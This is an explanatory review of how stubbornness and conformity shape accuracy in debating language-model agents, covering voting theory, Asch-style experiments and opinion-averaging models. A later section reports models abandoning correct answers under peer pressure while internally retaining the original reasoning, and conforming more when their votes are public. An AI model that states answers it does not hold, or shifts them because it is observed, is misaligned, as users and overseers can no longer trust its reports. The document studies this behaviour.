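# How agent stubbornness shapes collective accuracy in interacting language model systems

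## What a stubborn agent is and how groups of language models reach an answer

Agent stubbornness is the tendency of a language model to keep its own answer after reading the answers of other models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to prompts. Developers now often run several of them on one task, and each running copy, called an *agent*, produces answers and reads messages from the other agents. The agents may all be copies of one model, but they can still give different answers because a model normally chooses its words partly at random.

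Stubbornness can help or hurt a group's accuracy. An agent that keeps its answer when its peers disagree stops an error from spreading if the agent is right, but blocks a correction if the peers are right. Scholars modelled both effects in human juries and committees long before anyone ran language models together, and much of the theory of interacting agents borrows from that work.

### Voting, debate and pipelines

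A school arithmetic problem can illustrate the main ways of combining agents. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems does it hold? It holds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

In *independent voting*, each agent answers alone and a simple program returns the most common answer. If three agents answer 595, 595 and 225, the program returns 595. No agent reads another's answer, so stubbornness has no effect, which makes voting the natural baseline for groups whose agents do talk.

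In *multi-agent debate*, the agents first answer alone, then read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Yilun Du and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the method, used the treasure chest as an example. One agent's answer went from 225 to 560 to 595 over the rounds, while the other agent gave 595 throughout. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical recent set-up with three copies of one model. In every round after the first, each copy receives the question, its own previous response and the previous responses of the other two. A majority vote over the last round gives the group's answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this kind of set-up with versions in which each agent sees only some of its peers or a central agent merges the responses.

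A *pipeline* is a chain of agents in which each works on the previous agent's output. For the treasure chest, one agent might extract the three counts, another add them up and another write the reply. Suppose the first agent misreads "35 fewer rubies than diamonds" as "35 rubies". It passes on 175, 35 and 70, which the next agent correctly adds to get 280. There is no vote that could correct the mistake, so it survives unless a later agent goes back to the original question and gives its own reading more weight than the numbers it received.

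### What an agent can cling to

The usual measure of stubbornness comes from mathematical work on how opinions spread. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) defines stubbornness as an agent's attachment to its own initial opinion, measured by a number θ from 0 (not at all stubborn) to 1 (totally stubborn). In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which uses this parameter, each agent repeatedly updates its opinion to a weighted average of its initial opinion and the current opinions around it. The initial opinion has weight θ, and *deference*, the tendency to move towards what peers say, has weight 1 − θ. For example, an agent might start with a belief of 0.9 that the answer is 595 and hear from peers whose average belief is 0.3. If θ = 0.7, its next belief is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If θ = 0.2, its next belief is 0.42. If θ = 1, its belief stays at 0.9 in every round.

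The everyday word "stubborn" covers more than this. The agent that answered 225 and then 560 could be stubborn in three ways. If it is attached to its *first answer*, which is what θ represents, it keeps being pulled back towards 225. If it is attached to its *current answer*, it stays at 560 and its starting point no longer matters. If it has a *trained-in prior*, a belief fixed by the model's training, it drifts towards that belief whatever it first said and whatever its peers say, so it could end at 595 even if no agent had yet written that number.

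Experiments give some support for separating these. Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's response as the receiving agent's own previous response, leaving the wording unchanged. In the three models they tested, the relabelling multiplied the odds of the relabelled answer against its rival by roughly 2 to 4. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had about a fortieth of that effect. So labelling an answer as the agent's own from the last round makes the agent favour it, which is attachment to the current answer.

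Other evidence suggests that agents have a trained-in prior. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents rank possible diseases for a list of symptoms over five rounds of exchange. If agents only average current and initial beliefs, no belief can rise above the highest starting one, but in many runs the probability assigned to the correct disease did. Pokharel and Dantu attribute this to a hidden anchor in each agent, though their explanation predicted unseen runs well for only one of the three models, Llama-3.1-70B. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) also reports biases that do not depend on the agents' initial opinions, so the Friedkin-Johnsen model does not account for them.

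When agents stick to their first answers, the group keeps whatever variety it began with. A trained-in prior instead reduces variety when all the agents are copies of one model, because it leads them to the same answer even if none defers to the others.

A count of changed answers is not enough to measure stubbornness, because agents also change their answers without seeing anyone else's. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five GPT-4o agents to reconsider questions on which they had disagreed, without showing them any peer's answer, and 37% of the answers changed. Careful studies therefore include a *reflection control*, a comparison run in which agents revise as many times as in debate without seeing one another's answers. Rates also vary widely with the model and the task. In the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed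 74%. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) used questions of political and social opinion and found that recent models ended a full debate on the option they had started with in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons.

### What a vote gains when errors are independent

Majority voting is the baseline that debate has to beat. The Marquis de Condorcet published the arithmetic behind it in 1785. Suppose there are two possible answers, each agent is right with probability p, and the agents err independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum is 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.7, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, and a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time. As more agents are added, the probability of a correct majority keeps rising toward 1.

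The gain depends on p being above one half. Three agents with p = 0.4 have a correct majority only 35.2% of the time, and adding more agents lowers that percentage. With more than two possible answers, the condition is milder because wrong votes can split among several answers. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough group of independent agents almost surely picks the right answer as long as it is the single most probable one, even if its probability is well below one half.

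The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority leading by d votes is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), where p is the probability that a single agent is right. At p = 0.7, a unanimous group of three is right 92.7% of the time. If the group splits two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

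Voting fails when agents share their errors, because a vote corrects a mistake only if most of the other agents do not make the same mistake on the same question. If all three agents misread the line about rubies in the same way, they unanimously return 280. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves, for a standard model of correlated voters, that the accuracy of a majority of three falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ towards p, the accuracy of one agent, as the correlation between errors rises. Identical agents are together exactly as accurate as one alone. The errors of real models are partly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent.

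### Correcting and corrupting flips

Once agents revise after reading one another, an answer can change for better or worse. A *correcting flip* is a change from a wrong answer to the right one, and a *corrupting flip* is a change from the right answer to a wrong one. Let A be the share of agents that are right before a round, b the share of the wrong agents that make a correcting flip, and a the share of the right agents that make a corrupting flip. The round adds (1 − A)b to the share of right agents and takes away Aa, so accuracy changes by

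(1 − A)b − Aa.

This is bookkeeping and holds whatever causes the flips. Changes from one wrong answer to another drop out. Revision raises accuracy only if

b/a > A/(1 − A).

When A is 0.8, the right-hand side is 4. Out of 100 agents, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, so accuracy rises only if each wrong agent is more than four times as likely to flip as each right one. Reitich (2026) notes in *Correction and Corruption* that this threshold climbs steeply, from 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 to 19 at 0.95. At 0.95, if right agents flip more than about 5% of the time, even correcting every wrong agent would not make up the loss.

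In Reitich's own example, the net effect was negative for one model and positive for the other. He gave Mistral's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems to Llama 3.2, and then reversed the roles. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its wrong answers and corrupted 114 right ones. Mistral, which was much weaker when working alone, corrected 263 and corrupted 10. Corrections and corruptions can also be counted when a model revises its own work without peers, which Zhang (2026) studied in 29 models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, and when a team revises after a critic's comments, as in *SEPAL* (2026).

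| Revision | A before | b | a | b/a | Needed: A/(1 − A) | A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 reads Mistral's solution (Reitich) | 0.838 | 0.395 | 0.272 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 0.674 |
| Mistral reads Llama 3.2's solution (Reitich) | 0.346 | 0.804 | 0.058 | 13.9 | 0.5 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-70B revises alone, yes/no questions (Zhang) | 0.893 | 0.350 | 0.054 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 0.882 |
| Team's first exchange with a critic (*SEPAL*) | 0.726 | 0.237 | 0.044 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 0.759 |

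Llama-3.1-70B corrected its wrong answers at more than six times the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

The formula tracks the agents' average accuracy, and the accuracy of the group's vote may not change with it. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, individual agents answered 45.9% of disputed questions correctly after reading their peers' full reasoning, compared with 42.2% after reflection alone. Majority-vote accuracy over the whole question set was 77.35% in both conditions.

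### Level or distribution

If every agent becomes equally more stubborn and makes only a fraction k of the flips it would have made, good and bad alike, the two rates fall to ka and kb. The change in accuracy becomes k[(1 − A)b − Aa], which is smaller but has the same sign. With A = 0.8, b = 0.3 and a = 0.1, a round lowers the group's accuracy by 2 percentage points, or by 1 point if k is one half. If the rates stayed constant from round to round, accuracy would settle at b/(a + b) = 0.75 in both cases, but more slowly in the stubborn group. Uniform stubbornness therefore helps a group that is getting worse, by slowing its decline, and hurts one that is improving, by slowing its gains.

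Constant rates are a simplification, since an agent's chance of switching from a wrong answer to the right one depends on how many peers are right. When Hao and colleagues composed the peer answers themselves, agents gave the right answer 5.6% of the time with no correct peer among four and 89.2% of the time with three. But the basic prediction fits what happened when they discouraged deference. Without using the correct answers, they picked out the fifth of cases in which an agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer, and prompted those agents to think independently. Harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by about 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

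If agents that are right and agents that are wrong differ in stubbornness, a and b can change independently. Choi and colleagues ran debates in which any agent that gave the correct answer was locked into it, while the others kept revising. This sets a to zero but still allows wrong agents to correct themselves. On a test of formal logic, accuracy after five rounds was 68%, compared with 50% in ordinary debate. The method requires an experimenter who already knows the correct answers. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the relationships between debating agents as the state of the group changes. On a set of mathematics problems, correct minorities gave in to wrong majorities in 18% of cases, compared with 51% in ordinary debate, and wrong minorities accepted correct majorities more often. Accuracy rose from 76% to 85%.

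These results raise the question of whether a group's accuracy depends on how stubborn its agents are overall, or on which agents are stubborn and when. If it depends on which agents and when, a designer needs a way to tell, before the correct answer is known, which agents should hold firm and which should give way.

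## What makes a single model keep or give up its answer

A designer who wants the right agents to keep their answers has to know what makes a single agent change its answer. An agent's next answer can be affected by the question, its own earlier answer, its peers' messages, and simply being asked again. Experimenters separate these influences by changing one part of the prompt at a time.

### Asch's experiment on people and on models

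Many of these experiments follow a design from the 1950s by the psychologist Solomon Asch. He put one real participant in a room with seven to nine actors posing as participants. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. On some trials the actors, who spoke first, all gave the same plainly wrong answer. The real participants went along with them about 32% of the time. When a single actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

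In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) ran a text version on 12 openly downloadable models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it received the question again in a fresh prompt, below scripted answers from seven "participants" who all chose the same wrong option. Averaged over nine tasks, from comparing line lengths to solving logic puzzles, the models adopted the wrong option 13.3% of the time.

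Models tended to conform more on harder tasks. Soffer and colleagues ranked the tasks for each model by how badly the other eleven models did on them, and the average rank correlation between this measure of difficulty and conformity was 0.48. The same model could conform almost never on a task it solved reliably and more than 60% of the time on one it did not. It is sensible for an agent to rely on others when its own evidence is weak, provided that theirs is better.

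A lone dissenter helped the models far less than it helped Asch's participants. With one correct peer among the seven, average conformity was 14.1%, about the same as with none. It fell by up to 3.5 percentage points in the four models with at least 27 billion parameters, but rose in five of the smaller ones. Among the smaller models, conformity fell steeply only when the number of correct peers rose from two to four, which made them the majority. This looks more like counting votes than like the relief that one ally gives a person. That reading fits an earlier experiment in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), where Llama-3-8B lost much of its accuracy when other participants unanimously gave a wrong answer, but adding participants who disagreed with one another made little difference.

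### Which changes come from the peers

Hao and colleagues used the reflection control to separate changes caused by peers from those that would have happened anyway. Each agent went through three versions of the second round: the control, one in which it saw only its peers' answers, and one in which it also saw their reasoning. Hao and colleagues counted a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer in the control and switched to a peer's answer when it saw only the answers.

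Each of the 5,200 cases was one agent answering one question. The agent kept its answer in the reflection control in 3,277 cases, and 960 of these (29.3%) met the definition of conformity. In another 487 cases, the agent resisted the bare answers but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. In 55% of the 2,436 changes that a simpler count would attribute to the bare answers, the agent also changed its answer with no peers in view.

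Conformity in this strict sense corrected wrong answers more often than it replaced correct ones with errors. Of the 960 cases, 349 changed from wrong to correct, 295 from correct to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, subtracted a different baseline, which they measured by removing the speaker from a peer's message and keeping only the statement that some answer is correct. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, read a short inserted text and answered again. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the models abandoned.

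| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer stated six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same statements from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same answer from six named peers in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

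Of the expert panel's 79.4% rate, 10.3 points would have appeared if the model had simply been asked again. Stating a wrong answer added 56.2 points, and attributing it to experts added only 12.9 more. Labeling the source simply as a person even reduced the effect. The stated answer had to be a real option, because naming one that did not exist raised the rate only to 15.2%.

Even an unattributed sentence is some evidence, so the models' behaviour is not random. In a test on two of the models, introducing the sentences as an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97% to 52%. In another test on the same two models, six identical lines without a speaker led them to abandon 74.7% of their right answers, compared with 62.7% for six differently named speakers. Repetition can therefore sway a model as much as a real majority. When several agents are copies of one model and share an error, their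 matching messages add pressure on an agent that reads them but very little evidence.

Researchers disagree about whether peers mislead more easily than they correct. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four open models the answers of six scripted peers. Compared with a divided panel, six wrong peers raised the rate of switches from right to wrong answers from 15.6% to 62.9%, while six right peers raised the rate of switches from wrong to right only from 32.7% to 51.5%. But in the divided panel, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the baseline already favoured the right answer. The questions a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder for it, as Qu and colleagues point out.

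Other results are more balanced. Hu and Qu drew on the same pool of questions and found that repeating the right answer six times, without attributing it to a speaker, corrected 63.1% of wrong answers, while wrong repetitions corrupted 66.5% of right ones. Hao and colleagues compared agents with similar numbers of peers on their side. Wrong agents with at least one correct peer adopted the right answer 33% of the time, and right agents adopted a wrong one 24% of the time. So there is no good evidence that agents are generally drawn towards wrong answers. A more basic obstacle to correction is that an agent may have no right answer to copy. In the reflection control, 49% of the initially wrong agents that kept their answer had no correct peer.

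### The pull of the model's own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how a model responds to seeing its own previous answer. They mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed the model its answer or replaced it with "xx". It could also include advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy. This adviser was fictitious, so the experimenters could choose whether it agreed or disagreed. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to an option, rescaled to match how often the model was right.

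The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was shown to it and 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden. When the advice opposed its answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the model was shown its answer and given no advice, it never switched, and its confidence rose even though it had received no new information.

The effect depended on whom the answer was attributed to. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed it to a different model, the tested model changed its answer about as often whether they showed the attributed answer or hid it. This agrees with the relabelling experiment of Batra and colleagues, in which a peer's text had more influence when it was labelled as the agent's own response. The model also did more than copy the answer it saw. On the easy task of picking the even number out of two, it rejected the visible answer about three-quarters of the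 time when the experimenters had replaced its own answer with the wrong one.

The same model also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model assigns probability p to its chosen option, and an adviser with accuracy q picks the other one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the new probability as

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the rule gives 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. When the model's answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes after opposing advice, which would take it from 0.9 to about 0.63. After agreeing advice, its confidence changed by 1.10 times the prescribed amount, which is almost correct.

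The formula also implies that the model should switch only if p is below q. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should not change the model's answer. Yet when such an adviser disagreed and the model's own answer was hidden, the model switched more often than not if its confidence was below 0.77. For advisers with stated accuracies of 60% and 70%, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96, whereas the formula gives 0.6 and 0.7. Above these thresholds, the switching rate dropped abruptly.

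So a model can be both overconfident in its first choice and oversensitive to criticism. Its confidence rises more than it should when its own answer is visible and falls more than it should when a message opposes that answer. The net effect depends on what the prompt contains. GPT-4o also showed both effects.

Showing an agent its own earlier answer usually makes it more stubborn, sometimes by a large margin. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had three scripted peers assert the same wrong answer to factual questions that the agent had just answered correctly. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of the questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when that answer was replaced with the words "answer submitted". The same change raised the rate from 39% to 73% in Qwen3.6-27B and from 25% to 36% in Gemma-4-E4B. In Llama-3.1-8B the rate fell from 90% to 71%, though that model received its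 prompts in a different format. A designer would therefore have to check the effect on the specific model being used.

### What gives a peer's message its weight

Batra and colleagues split the messages that agents exchange in ordinary debate into answer and reasoning, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, open models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. They measured how much each part shifted the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own. On Qwen, the answer alone multiplied these odds by about 1.8, and the reasoning without its final line multiplied them by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the reasoning supplied 69% of the two effects combined on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. These shares do not measure the effect of argument alone, because reasoning usually reveals its conclusion even without the final line.

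Bad reasoning can persuade a model to change its answer. Hao and colleagues showed agents a message from a single peer with a wrong answer, in 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to be misled. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came alone, 78% when it came with generic text that solved nothing, and 87% when it came with a plausible false argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much harder to persuade. It adopted the answer 20% of the time when it came alone and 37% when it came with a plausible false argument, but generic text reduced adoption to 12%. A specific false argument was the most persuasive kind of message for both models and for Qwen3-Plus.

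Models also respond to how a peer is described, and a relevant track record influences them more than an impressive title. Batra and colleagues introduced the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that the model gave the peer's answer by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing the peer from an ordinary person to a professor multiplied those odds by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description at all.

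That ordering is reasonable, but the model cannot check whether the description is true. Soffer and colleagues labelled their seven wrong participants as AI systems that had passed safety training or an audit, which is irrelevant to whether they can solve a logic puzzle. Conformity still rose from 13.3% to 19.6%, and it fell to 6.2% when the participants were labelled as lacking the credential.

Group membership also affected how often models adopted a wrong answer. The experimenters told each model that it belonged to a colour group, to the AI participants among humans, or to its own family of models. On average, the models adopted the wrong answer 16.7% of the time when it came from their own group and 7.6% when it came from the other one. Even arbitrary colours had this effect, and models assigned to the blue group followed a green majority only 4.2% of the time. The exception was human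 majorities, which the models followed about as often as they followed participants without labels. The effect was much larger among people in a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues use for comparison, where the rates were 58% for a person's own group and 8% for the other.

Group labels can even make a correct answer counterproductive. When the majority came from the model's own group and one member of the other group gave the right answer, conformity to the majority rose to 21.4%, higher than with no dissenter. Most of these effects were no longer statistically significant when the models reasoned before answering. Designers have more reason to worry when agents from several companies exchange quick answers without reasoning, because the agent that spots a shared mistake may well be labelled as an outsider.

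### When the switch happens

An agent in a debate typically reads its peers' messages, writes out some reasoning and ends with an answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether the reasoning led to the answer. They took responses whose final answer differed from the agent's previous one, deleted the reasoning, and made the model choose an option immediately after reading the messages.

This forced choice already matched the eventual answer in 65.4% of the changes made in debate on Qwen, 52.4% on Llama and 48.5% on Gemma, compared with 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6% in the reflection control. On Qwen, inserting neutral filler of the same length as the missing reasoning made almost no difference, so the result does not depend on how much text comes before the choice. Inserting the model's own reasoning about another question reduced the gap between debate and reflection from 43 points to 5, so the early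 choice is easy to disturb.

In roughly half to two-thirds of the answer changes during debate, then, the agent would already have switched on reading its peers' responses, before it wrote its reasoning. That reasoning may still fairly explain why the peers' answer is better, but it is weak evidence that the agent worked through the question again before changing its answer.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Soffer and colleagues that reasoning before answering halved conformity, from 13.3% to 6.7%. A likely explanation is that their models saw the question in a fresh prompt with no earlier work on it, so reasoning gave them a chance to solve it, whereas a debating agent already has its previous response in its context. Among the agents that kept their answer in the debates, the forced choice matched that answer 97 to 99% of the time, so reasoning rarely returned an agent to its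 own answer once it had begun to lean towards its peers.

### Whether a model that yields has changed its mind

A person who gives in to a group may have come to agree with it or may only be saying so. Ni and Zou looked for a similar difference in models, using questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model has to identify Spain and then its capital, Madrid. If an agent's peers all say Rome and it then says Rome too, the question is whether Spain is still present in its internal computation.

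To find out, they used the *Jacobian lens*, a method that identifies the words a model's internal activity makes it likely to produce. They recorded how often the original middle step appeared among the top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means the step appeared no more often than chance, and 1 means it always appeared. Among agents that had given in, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. With the earlier answer hidden, the score was between 0.25 and 0.43 for all four. These agents could not reread their own answer, so they must have worked out the middle step of the right answer again while stating the wrong one.

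A model can represent a premise without believing it, so Ni and Zou tested whether strengthening the internal signal for the original middle step would restore the original answer in agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B it did so up to 41% of the time, compared with 8% when they strengthened the signal for an unrelated place. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and in the other two models there was no effect. They picked the most effective strength after seeing the results, so the gaps may be somewhat inflated. The agents that gave in also represented the middle step behind the peers' answer, such as Italy, more often than chance, so their internal state held material for both answers.

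In free debates among three copies of a model, a vote based on readings of these internal states after the first exchange was no more accurate than a vote on the agents' stated answers. For Qwen3.5-4B, the vote based on internal readings was right 71% of the time, compared with 76% for the stated answers. A low score is also weak evidence, because when the experimenters ordered agents to report a given answer regardless of their own, the trace of the original middle step almost vanished in three of the four models.

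Models' behaviour also suggests that some yielding may be only for show. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of six models tended to conform more when their votes were public. If an agent treated its peers' answers purely as evidence, it should not matter who sees its vote.

In some models, then, giving in changes what the agent says without erasing what it had worked out. But no experiment has yet shown that the agent still holds its old answer the way a person who silently disagrees does.

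### A fixed trait or a response to circumstances

Within a single experiment, stubbornness can look like a trait of the model. The results of Qu and colleagues differ enormously between models, and a model that resists wrong peers tends to resist right ones too:

| Model | Gives up a right answer when six peers are wrong | Gives up a wrong answer for the right one when six peers are right |
|---|---|---|
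| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

The trait did not carry over to a different experiment. Soffer and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a partly overlapping set of tasks and with seven wrong peers instead of six, and neither model conformed more than 16.9% of the time. Both experiments counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly. But Qu and colleagues kept the model's earlier answer in the conversation and asked it to reconsider, whereas Soffer and colleagues started a fresh prompt that told the model to be precise and confident. Nobody has tested which difference matters most. Small changes of wording do have an effect. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reconsider its answers, without showing it any from peers, it changed 16.7% of them, compared with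 8.8% when they asked it to answer again.

Stubbornness therefore depends on both the model and the situation. It can change with how hard the question is, whether the agent's own answer is visible, how the request is worded and how the peers are described, sometimes by more than the difference between two models. A value of θ estimated in one set-up may be badly wrong in another. Most of these experiments used small open models and scripted peers, and none included the strongest models of late 2026, so the direction of the effects matters more than the exact percentages.

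Because stubbornness varies from question to question, an agent could in principle hold firm mostly when it is right, which is what a group needs. It could use its confidence to decide when to do so, and in the city questions of Kumaran and colleagues, the model did change its mind less often when it was more confident. In Hu and Qu's experiments, however, the models' initial confidence barely predicted which right answers they would abandon. Even when a model had put more than 99% of its probability on the right answer, repeated statements of a wrong answer, attributed to no speaker, changed its answer more than half the time. After switching from a right answer to a wrong one, the models gave the wrong answer an average probability of 92%, so another agent that relied on stated confidence could not have told that anything had gone wrong.

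## Averaging opinions when some agents are stubborn

An agent's stubbornness depends on its situation, but the effect on a group is easiest to see in a model that holds stubbornness fixed. The standard models represent each agent's view as a number, such as the probability it gives to one answer, and treat a round of discussion as averaging these numbers.

### How averaging leads to consensus

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple procedure by which experts could agree on a probability. In every round, each expert replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs in the group:

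x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t).

Here x_i(t) is agent i's belief after round t. The *influence weight* w_ij is the share of attention that agent i gives to agent j. Each agent's weights, including the one on its own current belief, add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives an example with three agents in a line. In each round, the middle agent takes the average of all three beliefs, and each end agent averages its own belief with the middle agent's. Suppose their beliefs start at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, in order along the line. After one round they are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.45, after two rounds they are 0.6, 0.55 and 0.525, and eventually all three settle at about 0.557. This is lower than the plain average of the starting beliefs, 0.6, because the middle agent started lowest and has more influence than the others.

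Each agent's initial belief has a fixed share in the consensus. If c_j is the share of agent j, the shares satisfy

c_j = Σ_i c_i w_ij.

An agent therefore gets a large share by receiving attention from agents with large shares. In the line, the shares are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the middle agent's share is larger only because of its position. When attention is mutual and every agent divides it equally among those it reads, an agent's share is proportional to the number of agents it reads, counting itself if it gives weight to its own belief. In the line, those numbers are 2, 3 and 2.

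Averaging does not always lead to consensus. If all agents give some weight to their own current belief, they reach consensus from any starting point exactly when at least one agent can influence all the others, directly or through intermediaries. Two subgroups that never read each other will usually settle on different beliefs.

Agents that ignore their own current belief may never settle. Two agents that each adopt the other's belief will swap beliefs forever. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) gives an example with three agents. Agent 1 averages the beliefs of agents 2 and 3, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2. These agents reach consensus, with shares of influence of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. But if agent 3 copies agent 1 instead, their beliefs can oscillate forever. In an ordinary debate, each agent reads its own previous response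 as well as everyone else's, so the DeGroot model predicts consensus.

One round of averaging gives the same result as Bayes' rule if the agents' errors are independent and normally distributed, and each agent weights the others by how precise their information is. Later rounds are harder to justify because the agents do not correct for repeated information. In the line, for example, what agent 1 hears from the middle agent in the second round partly reflects agent 1's own initial belief.

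### When averaging makes a large group accurate

Golub and Jackson asked when this naive procedure still leads a large group to the truth. In their model, each agent starts with an estimate of an unknown quantity. The estimates are right on average and have independent errors, and no estimate is arbitrarily precise. They call a growing group *wise* if its final beliefs get arbitrarily close to the true value as the number of agents increases. They prove that the group is wise if and only if the largest share, max c_i, shrinks towards zero.

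This happens because the consensus is a weighted average of the initial estimates. The independent errors cancel out if every agent's weight becomes tiny as the group grows. But if one agent keeps a weight of, say, a third, a third of its error remains in the consensus however many agents join.

A debate with a central agent fails this condition. Suppose the central agent reads all n agents equally, including itself, while every other agent divides its attention equally between itself and the central agent. By the rule for mutual attention, the central agent's share is n/(3n − 2), which is 38% in a group of five and never falls below one third. If all the initial estimates are equally precise, the consensus of 100 such agents is only as precise as a plain average of about 8.5 independent estimates, and with any number of agents it stays less precise than an average of nine.

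An influential group can cause the same failure as a single central agent. Golub and Jackson show that a population is not wise if a limited number of its members keep receiving a substantial part of everyone else's attention, even indirectly. How quickly agents agree is unrelated to how accurate they become, so rapid agreement in a debate is not evidence that the answer is right. If all agents copy one agent, they agree after one round but are only as accurate as that agent. If they all weight everyone equally, they also agree after one round, but on the average of all the estimates.

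The theorem does not fully carry over to language models, whose errors are often correlated. It also concerns estimates that can err in either direction, whereas the probability an agent gives to the right answer can only err by falling below the ideal value of 1. Averaging many of these probabilities gives the agents' typical belief, which may be 0.7 or 0.3. With two possible answers, a large group with equal shares favours the right one only if that typical belief is above one half.

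### Adding a pull back to the initial belief

In a connected network whose members give some weight to their own beliefs, the DeGroot model always ends in complete agreement, which real groups often fail to reach. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" for a model to produce lasting division. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) discusses several answers, one of which is that some agents are stubborn. For example, an agent that gives equal weight to itself and to two agents with different fixed beliefs will settle halfway between them, so the three will never agree.

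The Friedkin-Johnsen model, whose usual source is Friedkin and Johnsen's *Social influence and opinions* (1990), allows any degree of stubbornness. With influence weights, the update rule is

x_i(t + 1) = θ_i s_i + (1 − θ_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t),

where s_i is agent i's initial belief and θ_i is its stubbornness. If every θ_i is 0, this is the DeGroot model.

The beliefs stop changing when each agent's belief equals θ_i times its initial belief plus 1 − θ_i times the weighted average of the current beliefs it reads. To write this for the whole group, let s be the list of initial beliefs, W the table of influence weights, Θ a table with the stubbornness values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I the identity matrix. The final beliefs are

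x* = (I − (I − Θ)W)⁻¹ Θ s.

In the matrix in front of s, the entry in row i and column j is the share that agent j's initial belief contributes to agent i's final belief. Each row adds up to 1. Unlike in the DeGroot model, the rows can differ, so agents can end with different beliefs.

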